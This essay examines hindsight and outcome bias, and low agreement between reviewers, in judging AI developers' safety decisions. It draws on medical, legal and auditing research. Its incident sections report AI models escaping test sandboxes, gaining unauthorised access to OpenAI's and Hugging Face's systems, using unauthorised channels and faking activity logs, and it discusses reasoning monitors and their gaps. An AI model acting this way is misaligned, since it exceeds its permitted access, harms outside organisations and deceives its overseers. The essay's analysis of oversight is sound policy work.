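Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiment on hindsight in 1975. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible endings. Those who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. Groups told of a different ending tended to rate that ending as more likely. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but the result still influenced their estimates.

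Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a judgment much closer to a regulator's. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge through the winter and prevent a flood that would otherwise do $1 million of damage. The operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

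One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. Others heard nearly the same testimony at a trial, after the city had gone without one and a flood had damaged a bakery. In the planning group, 6 of 25 people (24 percent) would have hired the operator. In the ordinary trial group, 15 of 26 (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. Yet a meteorologist had testified that the river reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years (about 8 percent) and never rose as high as the new bridge.

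The experiment has some weaknesses. A trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't, the mock jurors got no instruction about the burden of proof, and they decided alone. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the planners may have been the biased ones, because people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. That may well apply to AI, since nobody has lived through an epidemic started with a model's help. Even then, a developer that took the precautions most sensible people would have chosen in advance could still lose in court.

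### The same care with different endings

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the standard experiment on outcome bias in 1988. They gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical decisions to rate, which differed only in who decided and how the case ended. Each student saw both good and bad endings, and some repeated a rating they remembered giving earlier, which probably made the bias look smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people, who each read only one version. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Participants rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

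| Who decided | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The differences were 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original study. Every participant knew about the 8 percent risk, so they had little reason to think that a failure meant the odds had been misjudged.

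Most participants thought outcomes should count. When asked whether to take the outcome into account, every group averaged above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A regulator could correct that belief by telling its reviewers what standard to apply. But participants who already believed outcomes should not count still rated the failures lower, by 0.64 standard deviations. That group was small, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1, so this result is not a reliable guide to how much of the bias such an instruction would remove.

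Professionals also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version with the same care but a different injury, so that the injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they did the reverse.

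A Dutch experiment from June 2023, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, had a similar result with 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors. The supervisors scored trainees' diagnoses from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. The same diagnoses averaged 6.26 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly. Most of the supervisors' written comments were about the trainee's process. An appeal panel reading those comments would see criticism of the trainee's reasoning and might not suspect that the outcome had lowered the grade.

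Training in investigation may help somewhat. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents along with the findings of an investigation, and varied only whether the patient suffered little harm, severe harm or death. Participants' average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 after little harm to 3.25 after a death. The outcome influenced the 41 participants with expertise in patient safety less than it did the others, but ten of the 41 recommended punishing staff when the patient died, compared with six when the patient was barely harmed.

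Participants rated the incidents about 4 out of 5 for avoidability, whatever the injury. They apparently blamed the staff more for a death without thinking it had been easier to prevent. This is outcome bias with no sign of added hindsight bias, and evidence about what was foreseeable would not have corrected it.

Accounting researchers have found the same tendency in people who judge auditors. In a 1994 experiment by Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers, jurors who learned that a company had later run into trouble judged its auditor's decision more harshly. Many later studies support this finding. Joseph Brazel and colleagues found in 2016 that superiors marked down auditors who had sensibly investigated a suspicious figure, at some cost, and found nothing wrong. Managers who judged this way at an AI developer would discourage staff from checking doubtful results. If someone delayed a release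 for two days to rerun a test and got 63 instead of 62, a manager judging by the outcome would consider the two days wasted.

### When a bad outcome is evidence

It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers should ignore outcomes altogether, because careless people do cause more accidents. Suppose that 20 percent of release decisions are careless, and that serious harm follows within a year from 10 percent of the careless ones and 2 percent of the careful ones. Out of 1,000 decisions:

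| | Harm within a year | Quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Careless decisions | 20 | 180 |
| Careful decisions | 16 | 784 |
| Share that were careless | 56% | 19% |

When harm follows a decision, the chance that the decision was careless rises from 20 percent to about 56 percent. That is ample reason to open an inquiry but far too little for a verdict, because a regulator that penalised all 36 developers whose decisions were followed by harm would punish 16 that had been careful. A year without harm lowers the chance only from 20 percent to about 19. A regulator that investigates only after incidents would never examine 180 of the 200 careless decisions.

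How strongly harm indicates carelessness depends on how much care reduces the risk of harm. If careful decisions led to harm 8 percent of the time instead of 2, the chance that a harmful decision was careless would be only 24 percent. If instead harm were a hundred times rarer than the original rates for both careful and careless decisions, which is closer to the case of a catastrophe, that chance would stay at 56 percent. But a year without harm would then lower the original 20 percent chance of carelessness by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

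These figures describe what a reviewer should think before opening the file. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that an outcome is legitimate evidence about someone else's decision if that person may have known more about the danger than the reviewer does, and may now be unable or unwilling to share what they knew. Both conditions often hold for a developer after an attack. But the outcome adds less evidence as the reviewer learns what the developer knew and did, and a reviewer who knew all of it would learn nothing more about the decision from the attack.

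Suppose the file shows that the developer properly reran a doubtful test, and that 90 percent of careful developers and 30 percent of careless ones do this, whether or not harm follows. Of the 36 harmful decisions, about 14 careful ones and 6 careless ones would have such a file, so the chance of carelessness falls from 56 percent to 29 percent. The 29 percent already accounts for the attack because it is calculated only from harmful decisions, so a reviewer who then argues that somebody must have been careless because there was an attack is counting the attack twice.

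People also err in both directions. In 2008 Mark Peecher and David Piercey compared people's judgments of auditors with the probabilities that a calculation like this one gives. People were too harsh when the calculated chance of negligence was low and too lenient when it was high. A regulator that told its reviewers to go easier on developers could therefore make some of their judgments worse.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

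A real case to practise on occurred in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and gained unauthorised access to parts of OpenAI's own network and to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

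OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several earlier moments when someone could have acted.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
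| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to models using that channel to move around the network | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | An outage caused by the models' activity | Security staff made repairs, and the tests resumed |
| July 19 | Another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day connected them to Hugging Face |

Reading the table in this order makes the attack look almost inevitable, which is how hindsight bias works. The staff on call in June did not have the table, and they were watching models that OpenAI had told to practise hacking, so some strange activity was normal. To judge them fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts they handled that month. If there were 200 and all were harmless, letting the test continue would be an understandable mistake. The decision would be much harder to defend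 if this was the only alert that month to involve models moving around the network.

The May sighting is easier to judge because the criticism would hold even if the models had never attacked another company. A team saw models breaking a restriction, and the leaders who later decided how to respond did not understand what that team had seen, which was a failure of oversight. That lack of understanding also makes the decision to resume testing in July look less unreasonable, since the people who made it had fixed the problems they knew about.

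OpenAI judged its own response differently in two documents published on the same day. According to Axios, the company conceded in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, OpenAI wrote that they "should have". The second wording means that staff fell short of what the company expects of them, not just that a better response was possible, and hindsight is an odd basis for that criticism.

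OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding models, but not on these tests. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. However, that conclusion applies to the version it was running in late August, after weeks of investigating the incident. A fair reviewer would replay the events through the version available in early July. Whatever the result, hacking tests with the usual safeguards reduced seem an obvious place for monitoring, and a reviewer could have said so in June.

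Critics also question OpenAI's rating of its models. The company had treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Under its framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Others could dispute this, since the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws involved may not qualify. The attack is good evidence of what the research model could do in July, because even with luck, the model could only do what it was capable of. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5.6, which did less of the work, and it doesn't establish that OpenAI's earlier test results had pointed to Critical.

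No outside reviewer has yet published a full answer on the earlier decisions. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, investigated how the models behaved. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited both groups to June 26 through July 13, which excludes the May sighting. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been. California's lawsuit may produce an answer, but the court will already know the outcome.

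### What Anthropic found when it looked

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic started checking its own past cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those six runs affected three outside organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

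Anthropic's record contains a mistaken belief rather than a series of decisions like OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models in writing that the tests had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic had kept transcripts of every run, but nobody had reviewed them closely enough to notice. Its staff didn't know the risk existed, so Anthropic had not weighed and accepted it.

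A reviewer can still ask whether the staff should have known. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests would have helped. Companies often acknowledge this kind of thing after an incident, when every missing precaution looks obvious. Checking internet access would have looked sensible in advance too, because the safety of a hacking test depends on sealing it off, and the check takes little work compared with running more than 100,000 tests.

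Anthropic could learn almost nothing from the three quiet months before July, because neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic might never have investigated if OpenAI's models had not caused a public incident.

Comparing the two companies shows how a review after the fact can reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI comes out badly partly because its staff saw warnings, and the warnings left a trail for critics to follow. Anthropic's staff saw none for three months because they weren't looking closely. A reviewer who graded companies by the number of signals they missed would give the better mark to the one that had detected less. The reviewer should therefore ask first whether a company was looking where a sensible company would look, and only then how it responded to what it saw. (The EU's information requests to both companies touch on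 the first question.)

### Why California's law did not cover the attack

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, testified that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold".

The California State Assembly's analysis of the law lists what counts: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

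A remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It doesn't require an injury, but it has an exception for testing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is arguable, because the statute exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. The models also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. But the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state did not treat the attack as reportable.

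Most of SB 53's reporting duty depends on how much harm results. If the same models, with the same safeguards, had broken into a hospital and caused a patient's death, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the state. The law therefore introduces outcome bias before any review begins, because the outcome largely determines which cases the state hears about.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses, but the law would probably still leave out an attack that could affect only the developer's own network.

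### Hiding the outcome

Warning reviewers about hindsight does not seem to work. In a third version of the drawbridge experiment, the judge reminded the mock jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who heard no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite earlier experiments in which people failed to overcome the bias when researchers urged them to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers. However, in 2002 Peter Clarkson, Craig Emby and Vanessa Watt reported that strongly worded instructions reduced the effect among mock jurors judging an auditor. A warning is easy to give, so a regulator may as well include one, but it shouldn't rely on it.

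Reviewers who don't know the outcome can't be swayed by it. In both the Gurkha and drawbridge experiments, people who weren't told what had happened thought the event less likely than people who were told. To review the June 27 decision, a regulator could mix that alert with 29 others that OpenAI's responders handled that month, remove the dates and project names, and ask outside security specialists which tests they would have stopped. The other alerts are needed because reviewers who receive a single file will guess that something went wrong. If 25 out of 30 specialists would have made the same decision as the responders and let the test run, it was an ordinary decision that ended badly.

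Hiding the outcome from reviewers may be impractical for a famous incident. Most specialists have read about the Hugging Face attack, for example, and would probably recognise it. The most reliable approach is to hold the review before any outcome occurs. A regulator could have outsiders grade a release decision within a month and keep the grade sealed unless something happens later.

Hiding the outcome also throws away evidence, such as the fact that attackers used a trick already well known on the day of release.

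### Reviewing in stages

A two-stage review would keep that evidence. Reviewers would first see only what existed on the day of the decision, then write down a grade and their reasons. They would then learn the outcome, and could change the grade only by naming something it revealed about what the developer knew or could easily have found out. For example, they could not change a grade just because the filters failed, but they could if the filters failed against a trick that the developer's own contractor had reported in March.

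The evidence on withholding outcomes from reviewers comes mainly from split trials, in which jurors decide who was at fault before they hear about the injuries. Kamin and Rachlinski cite two studies suggesting that juries find defendants liable less often in split trials. These jurors still know that there was an accident, though, so the studies can't show how they would decide if they didn't. The studies also can't show whether the extra verdicts for defendants were correct. A staged review of AI decisions, in which reviewers judge the decision before they learn the outcome, seems promising, but somebody should test it on invented files with known flaws before a regulator depends on it.

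### Making the case for another outcome

Reviewers who must know the outcome can at least make the case for other outcomes. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't. The drawbridge jurors only had to imagine other outcomes, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect this is why the exercise didn't reduce the jurors' hindsight bias. A form for reviewers should therefore require them to write down reasons why other outcomes were possible.

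Asking reviewers to list more alternative outcomes would not necessarily be better. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently made the actual outcome seem more inevitable, while asking for two did not. Thinking of ten is hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

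For the June alert, a reviewer might write that the models could have run out of time, or that the repairs in July could have held. Writing this down should make the attack look less foreseeable. It probably reduces outcome bias less, since the people in the hospital study blamed staff more for a death even though they didn't rate it as more avoidable.

### Sampling decisions that ended well

The remedies so far improve the review of cases that somebody has already chosen. Suppose the regulator in the example above reviews every incident and also a random 100 of the 964 decisions that led to no incident. About 19 of those 100 will be careless, nearly as many as the 20 it finds among the incidents, and it can act on them before anyone is hurt.

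Doctors have made the same suggestion. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* recommends that surgeons discuss their successes as well as their complications, and ask "Did we get this right for the right reasons?" Random sampling is also feasible on a larger scale. *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions* describes a public health insurance system in which senior physicians re-graded 15 to 20 randomly chosen decisions by each claims reviewer. The physicians didn't know whose decisions they were reading, never graded colleagues from their own hospital, and marked each decision as appropriate, too lenient or too harsh. A regulator of AI developers should probably keep "too harsh" as an option, because a developer that blocks useful medical questions for no good reason has also judged badly.

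A sample also gives the regulator a standard of comparison. An inquiry might find that a memo from dissenting experts reached the chief executive a day late. If memos were also late in 40 percent of releases where nothing went wrong, the delay probably had little to do with what followed, though reviewers without that figure might blame it.

Sampling does not remove reviewers' bias. People who know that a release went well will tend to judge the decision behind it generously, so the regulator should mix cases where nothing went wrong with cases that ended badly, and hide the outcomes from reviewers.

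The regulator's choice of what to sample also matters. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs involved unauthorised access to outside systems, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one. An inspector who picked a few test environments and asked for proof that each was cut off from the internet would have had a much better chance of finding the problem, since one wrong setting could affect many runs. Major releases are few enough that a regulator could review them all. Sampling suits the smaller decisions that developers make by the hundred, such as dismissing alerts, waiving tests and granting exceptions to a safeguard.

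### Protections the law already has

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who co-authored the drawbridge experiment, argued in 1998 that judges have long understood hindsight bias and have adapted some legal doctrines to it. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs the defendant made after an accident. Courts often judge doctors by the customs of their profession, which existed before the injury. The business judgment rule keeps judges from second-guessing most decisions by corporate directors.

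The rule about repairs would be useful here. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a model's activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That standard did not exist in June, and the June decision might look indefensible if judged by it. If reviewers used such improvements against the companies that made them, other companies would have a reason to delay theirs. Regulators are not bound by the courts' rule, so they would have to adopt a similar one.

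Rachlinski later accepted that the law has adapted to hindsight bias in some areas and not in others. Ordinary negligence cases have little protection against it, which is why the drawbridge result is worrying. A doctrine against hindsight can also serve other purposes. American judges often dismiss investors' lawsuits as "fraud by hindsight", and in 2004 Mitu Gulati, Rachlinski and Donald Langevoort concluded that judges mostly used the phrase to dismiss cases they considered weak, without seriously examining whether hindsight had distorted anything. AI companies would have a strong incentive to use it in the same way.

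The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments that Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich reported in 2011, in which about 900 judges considered whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Some judges knew the search had turned up evidence of a crime, and others had to decide before it took place. Knowing the result raised the judges' estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed but made little difference to their rulings. One plausible explanation is that courts have decided thousands of search cases, so a judge can compare the facts with earlier rulings and hardly needs to estimate a probability.

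Reviewers of AI developers have no such collection of cases to consult. They could start to build one by publishing graded decisions, including some that ended well. In the meantime, a developer can write down before a test begins what would make it stop the test, so that reviewers can compare its conduct with what it wrote. If OpenAI had recorded in May that any unauthorised internet access would end a test, a reviewer could judge the staff on call in June against that rule instead of working out how worried a sensible person should have been.

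## Whether qualified reviewers agree with one another

Suppose a regulator sends the same release file to two specialists without telling them the outcome. If one rates the decision reasonable and the other rates it careless, the finding would depend on which one the regulator had asked. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent reviewers of the same case agree in their ratings, beyond what chance would produce. When it is low, another reviewer might well reverse the finding, so the finding is a poor basis for a penalty.

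Raw agreement is misleading when faults are rare, because reviewers can often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 release decisions and each calls six of them careless.

| | Second reviewer: careless | Second reviewer: sound |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: careless | 1 | 5 |
| First reviewer: sound | 5 | 89 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 decisions, but they would have agreed on about 89 if each had picked six at random to call careless. The chance that both would pick a given decision is 0.06 × 0.06, the chance that neither would is 0.94 × 0.94, and the two add up to 0.887. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. If each reviewer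 had called half the decisions careless and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

Kappa is unstable when faults are rare. If the two reviewers had agreed on three of the six files each marked as careless, instead of one, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.47.

### How often doctors agree about poor care

The same pattern appears in real data from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) had a second team re-read 318 records from two hospitals. The teams agreed on whether there was negligence in 93 percent of the records, but kappa was only 0.24. At least one team found negligence in 25 records, and both teams found it in four of those.

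The teams agreed more closely on whether medical care had injured the patient at all, with a kappa of 0.61. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* describes a similar pattern in a committee that re-read the records of patients who had died. Agreement among its members was good on whether care had caused harm but only fair on whether the harm was preventable. The Harvard figure for negligence may somewhat understate agreement, because the test compared only two teams and kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted any evidence of negligence.

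Other researchers have mostly found similarly low agreement. Goldman's 1992 review of peer-assessment studies found an average kappa of 0.31, according to *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2019).

In *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), two doctors from a group of 127 separately read each of 7,533 medical records from New York. In 971 cases, the two disagreed sharply about whether care had injured the patient, while they agreed that it had in only 757. They agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. This is discouraging for reviews of AI developers, because a developer's worst mistake may also be an omission, such as failing to run a test.

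The verdict also depends heavily on the reviewer. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 doctors to judge whether medical care had caused each of 319 bad outcomes. The most lenient doctor blamed care in 7 percent of cases and the strictest in 68 percent. The median kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.26, and there was no case in which all 30 blamed care. These doctors read short case reports instead of full records, which may explain why they agreed less than the Harvard teams did on a similar question.

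### Why preventable deaths became rarer with more reviewers

In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer reported on 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. Reviewers thought better care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, and rated 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. After adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best care.

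The adjustment for illness makes it hard to tell how much of that fall came from the reviewers. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) isolated the reviewers' effect by reanalysing the American deaths alongside 191 British deaths that 22 doctors had reviewed. About 9 percent of the individual ratings in each country called a death probably or definitely preventable. Once the researchers removed the inconsistency between reviewers, fewer than 1 percent of deaths qualified, because most of the deaths that some reviewer considered preventable would not have seemed so to a typical reviewer.

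Adding a few reviewers can still leave large errors. In simulations by Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007), a majority vote of three reviewers could overstate the share of preventable deaths by 50 to 100 percent, compared with using 50 reviewers per case.

Even a small error rate produces many false findings when reviewers examine a large number of sound decisions. Forster and colleagues estimated that the average doctor in their study recognised 64 percent of true cases and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the others. Suppose AI reviewers are equally accurate, and 50 of 1,000 release decisions are careless. A single reviewer would fault 32 careless decisions and about 160 sound ones. A majority of three would fault about 35 careless decisions and 73 sound ones, so most of the developers it blamed would still have done nothing wrong.

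Reviewers can also be too lenient. Rubin (1992) compared the findings of an official American review organisation with those of a separate study. The organisation passed 95 percent of the records that the study judged acceptable, but caught only 11 percent of those the study judged substandard. The study's reviewers could also be wrong, so some of the records the organisation missed may have been acceptable.

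### What forms, training and discussion improve

A detailed form helps reviewers agree most on the simplest questions. Strahl and colleagues gave 19 doctors a manual and two days of training, then had them grade 20 expert reports on whether people were fit to work. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the doctors' agreement was nearly 0.9 on whether a report used the standard cover and back page. It was 0.39 on whether the report's conclusions followed from its evidence, and 0.09 on how well the report related the patient's limitations to working life. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, because the quality of a developer's argument matters far more than its formatting.

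*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* also reports only moderate reliability in a large English review, even though the reviewers had training, a standard form and access to expert advice. Doctors who had reviewed more records tended to agree more in the New York study, but experience made no clear difference in the study by Forster and colleagues.

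A regulator could have all reviewers grade some of the same files, then adjust each reviewer's grades for strictness or leniency, but this would remove only some of the disagreement. In the British data that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues analysed, real differences between deaths accounted for 27 percent of the variation in ratings, and reviewers' general strictness for only 14 percent. Most of the rest came from reviewers judging particular cases differently for no consistent reason. Correcting perfectly for strictness would raise the reliability of one review from 0.27 to about 0.32.

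Agreement reached through discussion can be misleading. In one experiment, 13 doctors separately rated the care in 95 records, then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again. Agreement on the overall quality of care rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between doctors from different pairs. The opinion one pair settled on could easily differ from the one another pair would reach after reading the same record.

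Discussion may still help reviewers catch facts they missed. A regulator that wants both discussion and independent grades should record each reviewer's grade before they meet, and should not treat a committee's unanimous report as several independent opinions.

Better evidence about what works might help more than any of these methods. In *Profiling Quality of Care*, Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004) found a reliability of 0.46 for conditions where research gave doctors clear guidance, and 0.16 to 0.26 where it did not. AI safety is much closer to the second group, so expecting its reviewers to agree more than doctors do would be optimistic.

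### Accountants and bankers given the same facts

Auditors agree more than doctors on some questions. In 1974 Robert Ashton gave 63 auditors descriptions of 32 payroll systems and asked how strong the controls were. The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was about 0.70. Two years later Edward Joyce asked auditors how much work they would do given similar information, and the correlation was only about 0.37. A correlation ignores whether one auditor is stricter throughout, so these figures overstate agreement compared with kappa. Similarly, two AI reviewers might agree that a filter was weak but disagree about whether the developer should have delayed the release.

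Auditors also have to decide how large an error must be to matter to investors, a threshold they call materiality. Suppose a company has $100 million in profit and $4 billion in revenue. An auditor who uses 5 percent of profit gets a limit of $5 million, while one who uses half a percent of revenue gets $20 million. Both are common rules of thumb, but the two auditors would disagree about whether a $12 million error matters. Aasmund Eilifsen and William Messier compared the guidance of eight large American firms in 2015 and found very similar benchmarks and percentages. The firms had evidently come to agree by putting numbers in writing, though individual auditors still had to choose the benchmark.

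Experts' estimates of risk can differ widely even when they start from the same data. In an exercise the Basel Committee published in 2013, large banks ran their own models on the same hypothetical trading portfolio. The capital they would have had to hold ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. National regulators' extra requirements explained part of the difference, and the banks' modelling choices explained much of the rest.

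PCAOB inspectors often disagree with the audit firms they inspect. In 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, they found that the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence for at least part of it. One senior auditor had approved each of those opinions, and another had reviewed it. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits and the difficult parts of them, so these figures don't measure how often auditors in general disagree. The figures also don't show whether a second inspector would have reached the same finding.

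### Grading AI developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade AI developers' safety frameworks. It scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

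One researcher set the initial scores for three of the four subject areas, and another set those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. They acknowledge that reasonable people could still disagree, for example about whether a company had "partially" addressed a criterion (25 percent) or "moderately" addressed it (50 percent). Their account of the method includes no figure for agreement, and one would be hard to calculate because the later reviewers started from the initial scores. The experiment with pairs of doctors suggests that a different team might settle on quite different scores.

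This matters most when companies' scores are close. If the 65 criteria counted equally, moving one of them from 25 to 50 percent would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would put OpenAI, at 33 percent, ahead of Anthropic. Lifting Cohere near the top would take many more, so the broad division between strong and weak frameworks is more trustworthy than the exact ranking.

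Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, a site that rates AI companies' safety practices, also gave DeepMind 20 percent but gave Meta only 5. Most of this difference probably comes from the criteria, since AI Lab Watch also considers things outside the frameworks, such as safety research. But a regulator that relied on either score would be relying on the reviewer's choice of criteria as well as their grading.

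Stelling and colleagues also published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so another team could grade the same frameworks without looking at the first scores and measure the agreement with little work. Even high agreement would be weak evidence about release decisions, because the criteria cover what a framework promises, and a company can score well for having a threshold even if it is much too high.

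Several teams would have to judge the same file separately to measure agreement about release decisions. METR's reviews of Anthropic can't show how often reviewers agree, because a single team read Anthropic's argument and reported whether it agreed. A regulator could give 30 old release files to five teams and ask each team, for each file, whether the model had crossed its threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. It should do this before it penalises anyone based on one team's opinion.

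### How many reviewers a fair finding needs

Averaging independent reviews makes a finding more reliable. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). The average of twelve reviews, each with a reliability of 0.25, therefore has a reliability of 3 ÷ 3.75, or 0.80, which is a common minimum for decisions about a single case.

| Reliability of one review | Reviews needed for 0.80 | Reviews needed for 0.90 |
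|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (medical care with little clear guidance) | 21 | 48 |
| 0.25 (preventability of hospital deaths) | 12 | 27 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.46 (medical care with clear guidance) | 5 | 11 |

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of hospital deaths and concluded that, with a reliability between reviewers of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a case before it could confidently impose a sanction.

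A panel that only has to answer yes or no can be smaller if it is unanimous. Forster and colleagues calculated that three out of three doctors had to blame medical care for their verdict to have a 95 percent chance of being right. But medical care was to blame in almost half of their cases. If only 5 percent of release decisions were careless, three equally accurate reviewers who all found fault would be right about 74 percent of the time, and five out of five would have to find fault for that figure to pass 95 percent.

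All these calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but frontier AI has few specialists, and many of them have worked at the same companies and read the same papers. Twelve reviewers who share a mistaken belief about how hard it is to make a virus will agree on the same wrong answer.

Twelve full investigations would also be impractical, because repeating METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic twelve times would take more than six years of one person's work. It would take much less work for one team to gather the evidence and a dozen outsiders to grade it separately, but the outsiders would all miss whatever the team left out.

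### What disagreement does to each kind of review

Reviewers also disagree when they judge how a decision was made rather than how it turned out. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), specialists assessed the records of frail older patients. None of their ratings of how doctors had provided care had a reliability above 0.40, while five of their ratings of the patients' outcomes did. Reviewers of an AI developer will probably agree on whether a memo reached the chief executive before sign-off, but agree less on whether the chief executive had a good reason to ignore it.

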